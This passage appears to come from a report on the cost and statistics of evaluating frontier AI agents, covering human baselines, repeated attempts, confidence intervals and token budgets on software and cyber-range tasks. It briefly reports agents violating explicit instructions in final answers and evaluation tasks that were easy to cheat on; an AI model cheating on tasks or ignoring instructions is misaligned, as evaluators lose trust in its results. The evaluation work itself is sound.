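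Such checks only find what the evaluator thought to look for. A strong model can read the entire transcript with more open questions in mind. For a transcript of 200,000 tokens, this costs about $0.80 at Opus 5.5's input price, or $0.40 in a batch. A person who takes half an hour and earns $100 an hour costs $50. For the 2,000 attempts in the example that introduced the cost formula, a model would cost at most $1,600 and human readers $100,000. (The reading time and the pay are assumptions.)

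Human readers are most useful when the reason for a failure is unclear. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that agents violated explicit instructions in their final answer on more than 60% of failed tasks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Some of these agents may have done the work but presented it wrongly. A program marks them as failures along with agents that couldn't do the work, but a regulator who wants to know what the model can do needs to distinguish the two.

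### Building long tasks

Starace and colleagues wrote each marking scheme with an author of the original paper. Each scheme took an expert several full days of work, spread over several weeks of drafts and reviews. If several days means five, the 20 schemes took 20 person-weeks. They also found it hard to train others to write schemes of the same quality, so an evaluator cannot speed up the work simply by hiring more staff.

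METR tried to buy tasks from outsiders. In *Bounty*, its call for contributions, METR asked for tasks that would take a professional at least six hours and ideally, in some cases, more than 20. Contributors had to supply the virtual machine's files, automatic scoring and examples of human performance. METR offered $300 for every hour a professional would need, so a 20-hour task earned $6,000 and a 160-hour task would have earned $48,000. It has since paused the programme indefinitely.

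*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a drawback of paying by task length. The contributor to HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks, had to recruit a tester, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor is sure both were honest, but points out that METR's data lists 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard version.

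### Paying people for baselines

METR's time horizons depend on how long people take to complete tasks, which Kwa and colleagues measured using more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, one of the METR paper's authors puts the cost of these baselines at over $150,000, not counting bounties and infrastructure. That is about $59 an hour, which is consistent with the minimum pay of $50 an hour that Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

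METR calculates how long people take on a task using only their successful attempts. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so METR paid for about two attempts for each completion time it could use. RE-Bench used 71 attempts by experts. At eight hours each and $59 an hour, those attempts would have cost about $33,500, at least four times the rent for the GPUs the experts used (author's calculation).

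Some evaluators get human baselines more cheaply. MLE-bench uses Kaggle's old rankings for free, but the competitors often had weeks or months and used older technology. PaperBench had eight people who held or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning attempt four of its papers, with three people on each paper. After a week, only the best of the three attempts continued, which focused spending on the attempts most likely to set a high standard.

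Human baselines have lagged most for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. When a task has no reliable measurement, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from quality checks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

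Measuring the other 26 tasks would be expensive but possible. If they take 16 hours on average and METR needs six attempts to get three successes, the work would take about 2,500 hours and cost $147,000 at $59 an hour. This is roughly what METR had spent on all its earlier baselines. Suites for stronger models will need even longer tasks. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, so six attempts would cost $48,000, or somewhat less if people who fail give up early. He also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, because many would have to leave their jobs for a month.

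The missing measurements used to matter less. When the contributor to HCAST repeated METR's original analysis without the estimated times, the trend hardly changed, possibly because models at the time failed most of those tasks. Today's best models solve many of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, so the strongest models' scores now depend heavily on tasks whose length METR has only estimated.

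### Maintenance and new models

A test suite keeps costing money after it is finished. For the January update, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed 53, or 40% in total, because some descriptions were confusing, some tasks were easy to cheat on and some scoring programs had errors. If each of the 40 tasks with a new definition took two days to repair and test, the repairs alone took 16 person-weeks.

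METR also moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which AISI develops. To see whether the move had changed the scores, it compared five models' results on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, apparently because its scaffold suited them. METR didn't remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, since they would have needed significant changes to the scaffold.

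New models cause similar work. Several scaffolds that Kapoor and colleagues were using broke when an update to OpenAI's service made o3 and o4-mini reject a setting that the scaffolds relied on. Repairing a scaffold takes hours or days, but tuning one takes longer and affects the score more. In PaperBench, a scaffold that prevented agents from stopping early raised o1's score from 13.2% to 24.4% and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21.0% to 16.1%, reversing their order. At $400 per attempt, testing one more scaffold change on five papers costs $2,000 in model calls, plus the engineer's time.

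Evaluators seldom publish how long this work takes, so the table gives rough estimates, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It uses a rate of $4,000 per person-week, excluding overheads. This is in line with the annual salary of about $200,000 that *Bounty* uses as its example of a professional's pay.

| Work | Person-weeks (estimate) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building a cyber range with about 20 computers | 10–30 | $40,000–120,000 |
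| Building one 20-hour task with its environment and grader | 1–3 | $4,000–12,000 |
| Hosting a large open-weight model for the first time | 1–3 | $4,000–12,000 |
| Adapting a scaffold to a new model | 0.5–2 | $2,000–8,000 |
| Tuning prompts and scaffold for a new model | 2–6 | $8,000–24,000 |
| Reading 400 transcripts at half an hour each | 5 | $20,000 |

The last three kinds of work recur with every new model. Together they cost between $30,000 and $52,000, three to five times as much as the original PaperBench run with o1.

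## Repeated attempts and the price of statistical confidence

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces how two attempts by the open-weight model Qwen3-32B at the same software repair ended differently under identical conditions. The first 93 tokens of the model's reasoning were the same in both attempts, and then the wording differed slightly. In one attempt the model went on to search a narrow part of the code and put its repair in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and found the right place. Both attempts ran at temperature 0, which should make a model repeat its output exactly, but rounding and the way a server groups its requests still change the output.

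Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a total of 60,000 attempts. The score of a single combination varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten runs. A gain of two or three points measured from one run may therefore be luck. Many test reports still give the result of only a single run per agent, with no margin of error, according to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025).

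### Chance within a task and the choice of tasks

Repeating the attempts deals with only part of the uncertainty. Even an evaluator who knew exactly how often an agent succeeds on each of 100 tasks would get a different average from another 100 tasks of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a suite as a random draw from all the tasks that could have been in it. The variance of the average score then has two parts:

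**Var(mean) = σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(N × K)**

As in the cost formula, N is the number of tasks and K is the number of attempts per task. The variance between tasks, σ_b², measures how much the agent's true success rate varies across tasks. The variance between attempts at the same task, σ_w², is the average of p × (1 − p) over all tasks, where p is the agent's true success rate on a task. This product is largest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

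K appears only in the second term, so even an unlimited number of attempts does not reduce σ_b²/N. Miller gives an example in which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes σ_b² = 1/12 and σ_w² = 1/6. The table applies those values to one model at $8 per attempt, the figure from the example that introduced the cost formula. It excludes the cost of building tasks.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Running cost | Margin for all tasks of this kind | Margin for these tasks only |
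|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | $800 | ±9.8 points | ±8.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | $3,200 | ±6.9 | ±4.0 |
| 100 | 8 | $6,400 | ±6.3 | ±2.8 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | ±5.7 | 0 |
| 200 | 4 | $6,400 | ±4.9 | ±2.8 |
| 400 | 1 | $3,200 | ±4.9 | ±4.0 |

The last column, which leaves out the first term of the formula, is the right one for an engineer who wants to know whether a new scaffold raises the score on this particular suite. A regulator who wants to know how well a model can break into computers in general needs the column before it. Even the margin in that column assumes that the tasks are a fair sample. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

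A common mistake is to count every attempt as if it were a new task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and got a standard error of 7.3 points when they treated tasks and attempts as separate levels. When they treated all 400 attempts as independent, they got 2.5 points, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is.

Repetition helps more when an agent often passes a problem on some attempts and fails it on others. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five attempts at each problem under each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five times or failed all five times. Unlimited repetition could therefore narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

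Those were single answers at a low temperature, and agents probably vary more. The results of Bjarnason and colleagues allow a rough check. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for software work, averaged 34.4% in one scaffold, and the scores of its ten passes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Over 500 tasks, this implies that σ_w² and σ_b² were both about 0.11, so unlimited repetition could have narrowed the interval by about 29%. For Devstral 2, a stronger model in a different scaffold, the same sum gives 14%. (This is arithmetic, and a standard deviation from ten passes is itself imprecise.)

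### The best number of attempts per task

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between new tasks and more attempts at the old ones. Suppose a new task costs c_t and an attempt costs c_a. Then N tasks with K attempts each cost N × (c_t + K × c_a), and a budget of B pays for N = B/(c_t + K × c_a) tasks. Putting this N into the variance formula gives:

**Var(mean) = (σ_b² + σ_w²/K) × (c_t + K × c_a) / B**

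Multiplying out the brackets produces four terms, and only two of them contain K. One, K × σ_b² × c_a, grows with K. The other, σ_w² × c_t/K, shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, so:

**Best K = √((σ_w² × c_t) / (σ_b² × c_a))**

Zhou and colleagues use the same formula. If ready-made tasks are free and plentiful, the evaluator should attempt each one once and use the whole budget to cover more tasks. More attempts per task are justified when tasks are expensive relative to attempts.

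In the table, $8,000 is the middle of the earlier rough estimate for building a 20-hour task, and $400 is that cost divided among 20 models. An attempt costs either $8 or the $85 that AISI paid in tokens for a long attempt with Claude Opus 4.6. The last two columns set σ_w²/σ_b² to 2, as in Miller's example, and to 0.34, the median that Zhou and colleagues measured.

| Task price per model | Attempt price | Best K if the ratio is 2 | Best K if the ratio is 0.34 |
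|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | any | 1 | 1 |
| $400 | $85 | 3 | 1 |
| $400 | $8 | 10 | 4 |
| $8,000 | $85 | 14 | 6 |
| $8,000 | $8 | 45 | 18 |

An evaluator doesn't need to choose the best K exactly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that making five attempts per task widens the interval by only 1.3% when 16 would be ideal, and by 9% when one or two would be. But one attempt per task is not enough to estimate σ_w² and σ_b² separately, so they recommend a pilot with two or three.

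K can also differ from task to task, since a task that the agent always solves needs few attempts. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) notes, however, that evaluators don't know in advance which tasks are noisy, and that finding out uses part of the budget. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that a method for dividing a budget of 1,100 answers between new tasks and repeats narrowed the interval by a median of 30.6% compared with random sampling. The test used coding problems rather than long agent tasks.

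These formulas help judge a widely quoted estimate of the cost of reliable testing. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine test sets, or about $1.84 per attempt. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a statistically credible version would run everything eight times and cost about $320,000.

The multiplication is correct if the price per attempt stays the same, but whether the extra $280,000 is well spent depends on the question being asked. Eight runs narrow the confidence interval by 65% if the aim is to rank agents on exactly these tasks. If the aim is to draw conclusions about other tasks of the same kind, the interval narrows by 35% with Miller's values and by only 12% with the median ratio from Zhou and colleagues. In that case, much of the money would be better spent on new tasks. The leaderboard's organisers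 have since paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

### Telling two models apart

Evaluators who compare two models should give both the same tasks and analyse the difference in score on each task. Models tend to find the same tasks hard, so much of the variation between tasks cancels out at no extra cost. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed:

**N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²**

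Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the two models' true success rates. The within-task variances of models A and B are σ_A² and σ_B². The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test a power of 80%, which is its chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference between two models requires 969 questions, even with no chance variation within each question. His example sets ω², the variance across questions of the difference between the models' expected scores, at 1/9. But the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes between the models gives 1/12, so the answer should be about 727. Either number is far more than any suite of long agent tasks contains. With ω² at 1/12 and a within-question variance (σ_w²) of 1/6 for both models, 100 tasks with four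 attempts each can reliably detect only differences of 11 points or more. Doubling the attempts lowers this threshold to 10 points, and doubling the tasks lowers it to 8.

An evaluator who cares only about the tasks in the suite can detect smaller differences between agents by adding attempts, but halving the detectable difference takes four times as many. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of noise, detecting a two-point difference on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine passes per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. At $8 per attempt at a task, comparing two agents would cost $72,000 for the two-point difference and $288,000 for the one-point difference.

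Published rankings often lack this precision. When Zhou and colleagues accounted for uncertainty from the choice of problems, they could not tell which model was better in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their own ranking of 16 models.

### Ten attempts at The Last Ones

A cyber range is so expensive to build that an institute may have only one or two. The number of tasks is then fixed, so testers can gain precision only by repeating attempts. The resulting confidence interval describes the model's success rate on that range under those conditions, but doesn't measure how the model would do on a different network.

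The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

The usual formula for a 95% interval works poorly with so few results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data for which they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. If every attempt fails, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the evaluator could be certain. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for a success rate of p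 in n attempts is:

**(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)**

Three completions in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 60%, and six in ten give 31% to 83%. Some evaluators would not calculate an interval from so little data. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

The two intervals overlap widely, so these attempts alone don't show that the newer version is better. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a 37% chance that two equally able models with nine completions between them would differ by at least this much. But AISI had other evidence of improvement. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

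If the true rates are 30% and 60%, how many attempts would it take to tell the models apart? For two success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the standard formula is:

**n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²**

For success rates of 30% and 60%, the required number of attempts is (1.38 + 0.56)²/0.09, or about 42 with each model. With ten attempts each, an evaluator would detect even this large difference only about one time in four.

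The next table shows the cost of several designs. Each attempt costs $85 in tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 or an estimated $425 for Mythos Preview, plus $20 to rent the simulated network. The totals assume that every attempt uses its full budget of 100 million tokens and that both models in a comparison cost the same.

| Design | Attempts | At $105 each | At $445 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's design, for one model | 10 | $1,050 | $4,450 |
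| Measure a rate near 30% to within 10 points | 81 | $8,500 | $36,000 |
| Tell 30% from 60%, with two models | 84 | $8,800 | $37,400 |
| Show that a rate is below 1% | 299 | $31,400 | $133,100 |

All but the largest of these sums are below the $40,000–120,000 it may cost to build such a range, so an institute that has already built one gets good value from a moderate number of additional attempts. But showing that Mythos Preview's success rate is below 1% could cost more than the range itself. Before a model's release, time may be a tighter limit than money. If an attempt takes ten hours and the institute runs ten at once, 299 attempts take more than 12 days.

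Measuring partial progress also gives more information than recording only a pass or fail. The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. An evaluator can see that gap even among attempts that never reach the end, though the steps are not equally difficult. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) also scores the finished work on a continuous scale rather than against a pass mark, using 52 runs of each combination on a single programming task.

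### When the agent never succeeds

Regulators are often most interested in tasks that a model has never completed, where it is tempting to read zero successes as zero ability. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate is still 26%. For larger samples, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so 100 straight failures lower it to about 3%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

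AISI made only five attempts with the full 100 million tokens for some earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.5. None of these attempts completed The Last Ones, but five failures alone are consistent with a success rate of up to 45%. The number of steps completed makes such a high rate unlikely, which is another reason to record partial progress.

A low success rate can still matter if an attacker can afford to keep trying. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts in an evaluation. An attacker who made 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, for $25,500 in tokens at the estimated Mythos price.

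Evaluators don't always have to pay for all 299 attempts. If they only want to know whether a model can complete the range at all, they can stop at the first success. A model that succeeds 30% of the time gets there in 3.3 attempts on average. Estimating the success rate takes a larger, planned sample, because a test that stops at a success tends to overstate the rate. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examines Bayesian stopping rules for much larger suites, in which running 200 test sets of 1,000 questions five times each would take a million calls.

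A bound on the success rate applies only to the configuration tested, so showing that a model almost never succeeds within one token budget doesn't rule out success with twice the budget. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens and expected further progress beyond that.

### Success once, on average and every time

The same attempts can produce three measures of success. The table shows all three for one task with a true success rate of 30% and five independent attempts.

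| Measure | Formula | Result | Risk question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | p | 30% | How often does a single try work? |
| At least one success in k attempts, written pass@k | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 83% | Can someone who keeps trying succeed? |
| Success in all k attempts, written pass^k | p^k | 0.2% | Can someone rely on it every time? |

Success at least once is a suitable measure when an attacker needs to succeed only once, as in breaking into a network. It is appropriate only if the attacker can recognise success and failed attempts do no harm. Failed attempts do no harm in The Last Ones, because alarms there have no consequences. In a defended network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and make later ones harder. Success in every attempt is the better measure when a single failure is costly, as in customer service or in an attack that gets only one chance.

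Evaluators can estimate these measures by looking at every possible group of k attempts. AISI's ten attempts with the first version of Mythos Preview contain 252 groups of five. Of those groups, 21 contain only failures, so the estimate for at least one success is 231/252, or 92%. Putting 30% into the formula gives 83%, and this method tends to give estimates that are too low, as Milletarì and Kundu's analysis implies. The uncertainty is much larger than the difference between the two methods, because the interval from 11% to 60% for a single attempt becomes 43% to 99% for at least one success in five.

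For a suite, evaluators have to calculate each measure task by task and then average the results. Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, while a second solves each task half the time. Both have an average success rate of 50%. With five attempts at each task, the first agent solves 50% of the tasks at least once and 50% every time, but the second solves 97% at least once and only 3% every time.

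Real agents fall between these extremes. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. Devstral 2 solved 63.5% on average, 76.2% at least once and 49.1% in all five.

An older and more famous example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tested agents on serving customers played by another model. On 115 tasks in an online shop, GPT-4o had an average success rate of 61.2%, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on slightly under 25% of tasks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* summarises this as a fall from 60% on a single run to 25% over eight runs.

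The 25% is lower than the 61.2% because it counts only tasks the agent completed on every attempt, not because the agent got worse with repetition. It would have been 2% if every task had the same 61.2% success rate, so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. GPT-4o is an old model, so the figures are no guide to current agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also runs repeated trials on τ-bench and, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, finds that reliability has improved only slightly as models have become more capable.

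Testing for success in all eight attempts requires at least eight passes over the 115 tasks. Yao and colleagues paid $0.61 per conversation ($0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer), so eight passes would cost about $560. But they also put the cost of a single pass at around $200, which doesn't match their price per conversation and would bring the total to about $1,600.

Repeated success can also come from a faulty task. Kapoor and colleagues note that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks in τ-bench. It would pass those tasks every time, so extra attempts would only make the result look more reliable.

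### Too few long tasks

Because long tasks are scarce, the strongest models have the widest margins of error. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 95% interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours.

METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding where it crosses 50%. When a model still solves most of the longest tasks, the data don't show where its success rate starts to fall, so the curve has to extend beyond those tasks to reach 50%. More attempts at the same tasks would confirm that the model solves them but provide almost no information about longer ones.

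AISI has the same problem in cybersecurity. Its suite for measuring time horizons contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of tasks and then of attempts, to account for both sources of error. The upper limits of these intervals are very high for the latest models, and without the token cap the success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

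Hierarchical Bayesian models are another way to handle several levels of data. AISI introduced one such framework, HiBayES, in May 2025, according to its *Science of Evaluations*. These models estimate each task's success rate together with the distribution of rates across the suite, so results on other tasks moderate an extreme estimate for any one task. For example, if rates across the suite are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the best estimate for a task with four failures in four attempts is 17% rather than zero. This approach is particularly useful when tasks have few or unequal numbers of attempts, but the estimates depend on how well the assumed distribution fits.

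No statistical method can make up for missing tasks. If the six long tasks were a random sample of similar ones, solving all six would show with 95% confidence only that the model can solve at least 61% of such tasks. To raise that lower bound to 90%, the model would have to solve 29 out of 29 tasks. At the earlier rough estimate of $4,000–12,000 per 20-hour task, building the additional 23 would cost $92,000–276,000.

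## How token use grows with task length and model capability

Long tasks cost more to run as well as to build, because agents process more tokens on them. In July 2026, AISI compared token use with human time on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. METR's data cover 20 models, the oldest from March 2023, and AISI's cover 11 models from April 2025 to April 2026. For each task, AISI used the lowest token count from any model's successful attempt. This count leaves out most false starts and needless checks, so it should be close to the minimum an agent needs for the task.

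This minimum rises with human time roughly as a power law:

**T_min = c × h^b**

Here h is the time a skilled person takes, c is a constant, and the exponent b is about 0.7 to 1.0. A task twice as long needs twice as many tokens if b is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if b is 0.7. The minimum number of tokens for a 40-hour task (a full working week) is therefore between 13 (40^0.7) and 40 times the minimum for a one-hour task.

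AISI also gives rounded examples. A task of one minute costs an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task costs millions, and a week's work costs billions. These rise much faster than the exponent allows:

| From | To | Increase in human time | Increase the exponent allows | Increase in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | One hour | 60 times | 18–60 times | about 1,000 times |
| One hour | 40 hours | 40 times | 13–40 times | about 1,000 times |
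| One minute | 40 hours | 2,400 times | 230–2,400 times | about 1 million times |

The examples imply an exponent of about 1.8. Rounding can close the gap only in an extreme case. If a week's work takes exactly one billion tokens, an exponent of 1 puts an hour at 25 million and a minute at about 420,000, which few people would call "thousands". Perhaps the examples describe typical attempts and the exponent describes those that used the fewest tokens. AISI doesn't explain the difference, but said the full analysis was forthcoming.

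It is safer to base a budget on a measured case. None of the models AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, which takes an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Extrapolating from that result gives a minimum of 50–60 million tokens for a 40-hour task and 130–240 million for a 160-hour task. Actual use can be far higher. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to one billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

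The exponent is lower than the earlier calculations on repeated input might suggest. If the number of steps rises in proportion to human time, an agent that resends its whole history has an exponent of 2, and compaction lowers it to 1. Agents may need fewer steps per human hour on long tasks, which would lower it further. The data could also make the curve look flatter than it is, because they exclude long tasks that need more tokens than the cap allowed. A second bias makes it look steeper, because more models solve the short tasks, so AISI had more successes from which to pick the one that used the fewest tokens.

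The power law predicts token use poorly for any single task. On the 500 software repairs that Bai and colleagues studied, experts' difficulty ratings predicted token use only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (1 would be perfect agreement). About 7% of the repairs that experts rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour. This is compatible with AISI's result, because going from 15 minutes to an hour should raise the minimum only 2.6 to 4 times, and the most expensive of four attempts at the same repair costs about twice as much as the cheapest. Task length matters much more in a suite whose tasks range from minutes to days.

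Human time is also an imprecise measure of difficulty. *Think Fast* (2026) tests models that have to answer without writing out any reasoning. It measures a question's difficulty both by the time people need to answer it and by the number of tokens o3-mini needs to reason it through. The 95% interval for the difficulty at which GPT-5.5 answers half the questions correctly is 0.8 to 62 minutes in human time, but only 950 to 2,400 in o3-mini tokens.

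### What each doubling of the budget buys

A budget above the minimum makes success possible, and a larger one usually makes it more likely. AISI and Irregular tested this with budgets of 50 million tokens and 1,000 steps, using parts of their private cyber suites and models released before and during November 2025. Both organisations used compaction or a similar method. The newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in the field, while the older models gained less.

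In AISI's results, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If S is the success rate at a budget of T tokens, S₀ is the rate at a smaller budget T₀, and d is the gain per doubling, then:

**S = S₀ + d × log₂(T/T₀)**

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or 5.4 points per doubling. The table extrapolates from this example by calculation, assuming the same gain for each doubling.

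| Token budget per attempt | Success rate | Extra tokens for the last 5.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | |
| 4 million | 10% | 2 million |
| 8 million | 16% | 4 million |
| 16 million | 21% | 8 million |
| 32 million | 27% | 16 million |
| 64 million | 32% | 32 million |
| 128 million | 37% | 64 million |

Equal gains in success rate therefore require exponentially more tokens. If this trend continued, the model would need about 660 million tokens per attempt to succeed half the time. Success rates cannot rise in a straight line forever, but AISI's were still rising at 50 million tokens. Agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a suite of 70 tasks, that would be five or six, so the exact percentage is uncertain. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate success rates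 precisely.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell et al., 2026) explains the straight line by looking at individual tasks. On each task, an agent rarely succeeds below a certain budget, and above it the success rate rises steeply over a fairly narrow range. Because the tasks in a suite have different thresholds, their steep curves combine into a smooth one.

The power law suggests where those thresholds lie. If the minimum number of tokens grows as task length raised to a power of 0.7 to 1.0, doubling the budget is enough for tasks 2 to 2.7 times as long. Scores on a suite with equally many tasks of 1–2 hours, 2–4 hours, 4–8 hours and so on would then rise by about the same number of points with each doubling of the budget. The slope therefore depends partly on the choice of tasks. In a suite with few tasks longer than eight hours, the curve flattens once agents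 have solved those few, even if more tokens would help the agents complete longer work.

Irregular proposes judging the economics of a task by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. On hard challenges, the cost per success falls as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rises as failing attempts run longer. AISI recommends looking for the budget that minimizes the cost per success, to estimate capability without overspending.

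The budget that minimizes tokens per success can be far too small for a capability evaluation. In the example above, that budget is about 2.9 million tokens per attempt, if every attempt uses its full allowance. Each success then takes 37 million tokens, compared with 167 million at a budget of 50 million. But the success rate is under 8% at the smaller budget, and the same model can reach 30% at the larger one. A regulator who wants to know how capable the model is therefore needs to test well above 2.9 million tokens, even though that budget shows how an attacker could get successes with the fewest tokens.

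On a single hard task, the lowest point is more informative, because smaller budgets may produce no successes. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a locally run model with a cap of 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks, because it had used up its allowance before writing anything. With a cap of 230,000, it passed 32 of 62. Doubling the cap also cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of at least eight.

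Jorgensen and colleagues describe a full evaluation as five attempts at each of 107 tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. That allows 26.75 billion tokens for one model, or about $23,000 at the average price AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6. Doubling the cap could double that cost for a gain of a few points.

### Where extra tokens stop helping

AISI and Irregular tested only cyber tasks. McFadyen and colleagues checked whether the pattern holds in other fields, using 12 models and seven test sets in all. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and added AISI's existing results for its short cyber tasks and The Last Ones. The agents made five attempts per task under each condition.

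In the five new tests, an agent could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. It learned whether each answer was right in one condition, and only that the software had saved the answer in the other. An attempt ended early if the agent gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any answer was right, which is generous to an agent that wouldn't have known which answer to keep.

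The table compares results at the largest budget other evaluators typically use with results at the larger budget in this study. The last column is a calculation that adjusts for some budgets growing much more than others.

| Test | Tasks | Typical budget | Larger budget | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
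| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose only slightly, but the token budget also rose by only about a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain was almost as large as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems, so the average gain of 11.7 points amounts to 1.4 problems. Gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also varied widely between models.

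The clearest plateau is on HealthBench, where all six models stopped improving within the typical 16,000 tokens. Using more tokens than that adds almost nothing, at least with this scaffold and grader. A larger token budget helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and a model giving medical advice gets no such feedback.

SWE-Bench Pro levels off at a much higher budget. According to AISI's summary of the same research, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench by about 25%. Going from 16 million to 30 million adds only 0.3 points because most of the improvement comes before that. An evaluator who saw only this small gain might wrongly conclude that 1 million tokens is enough.

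On AISI's short cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, got stuck early, while the newest, a later version of Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

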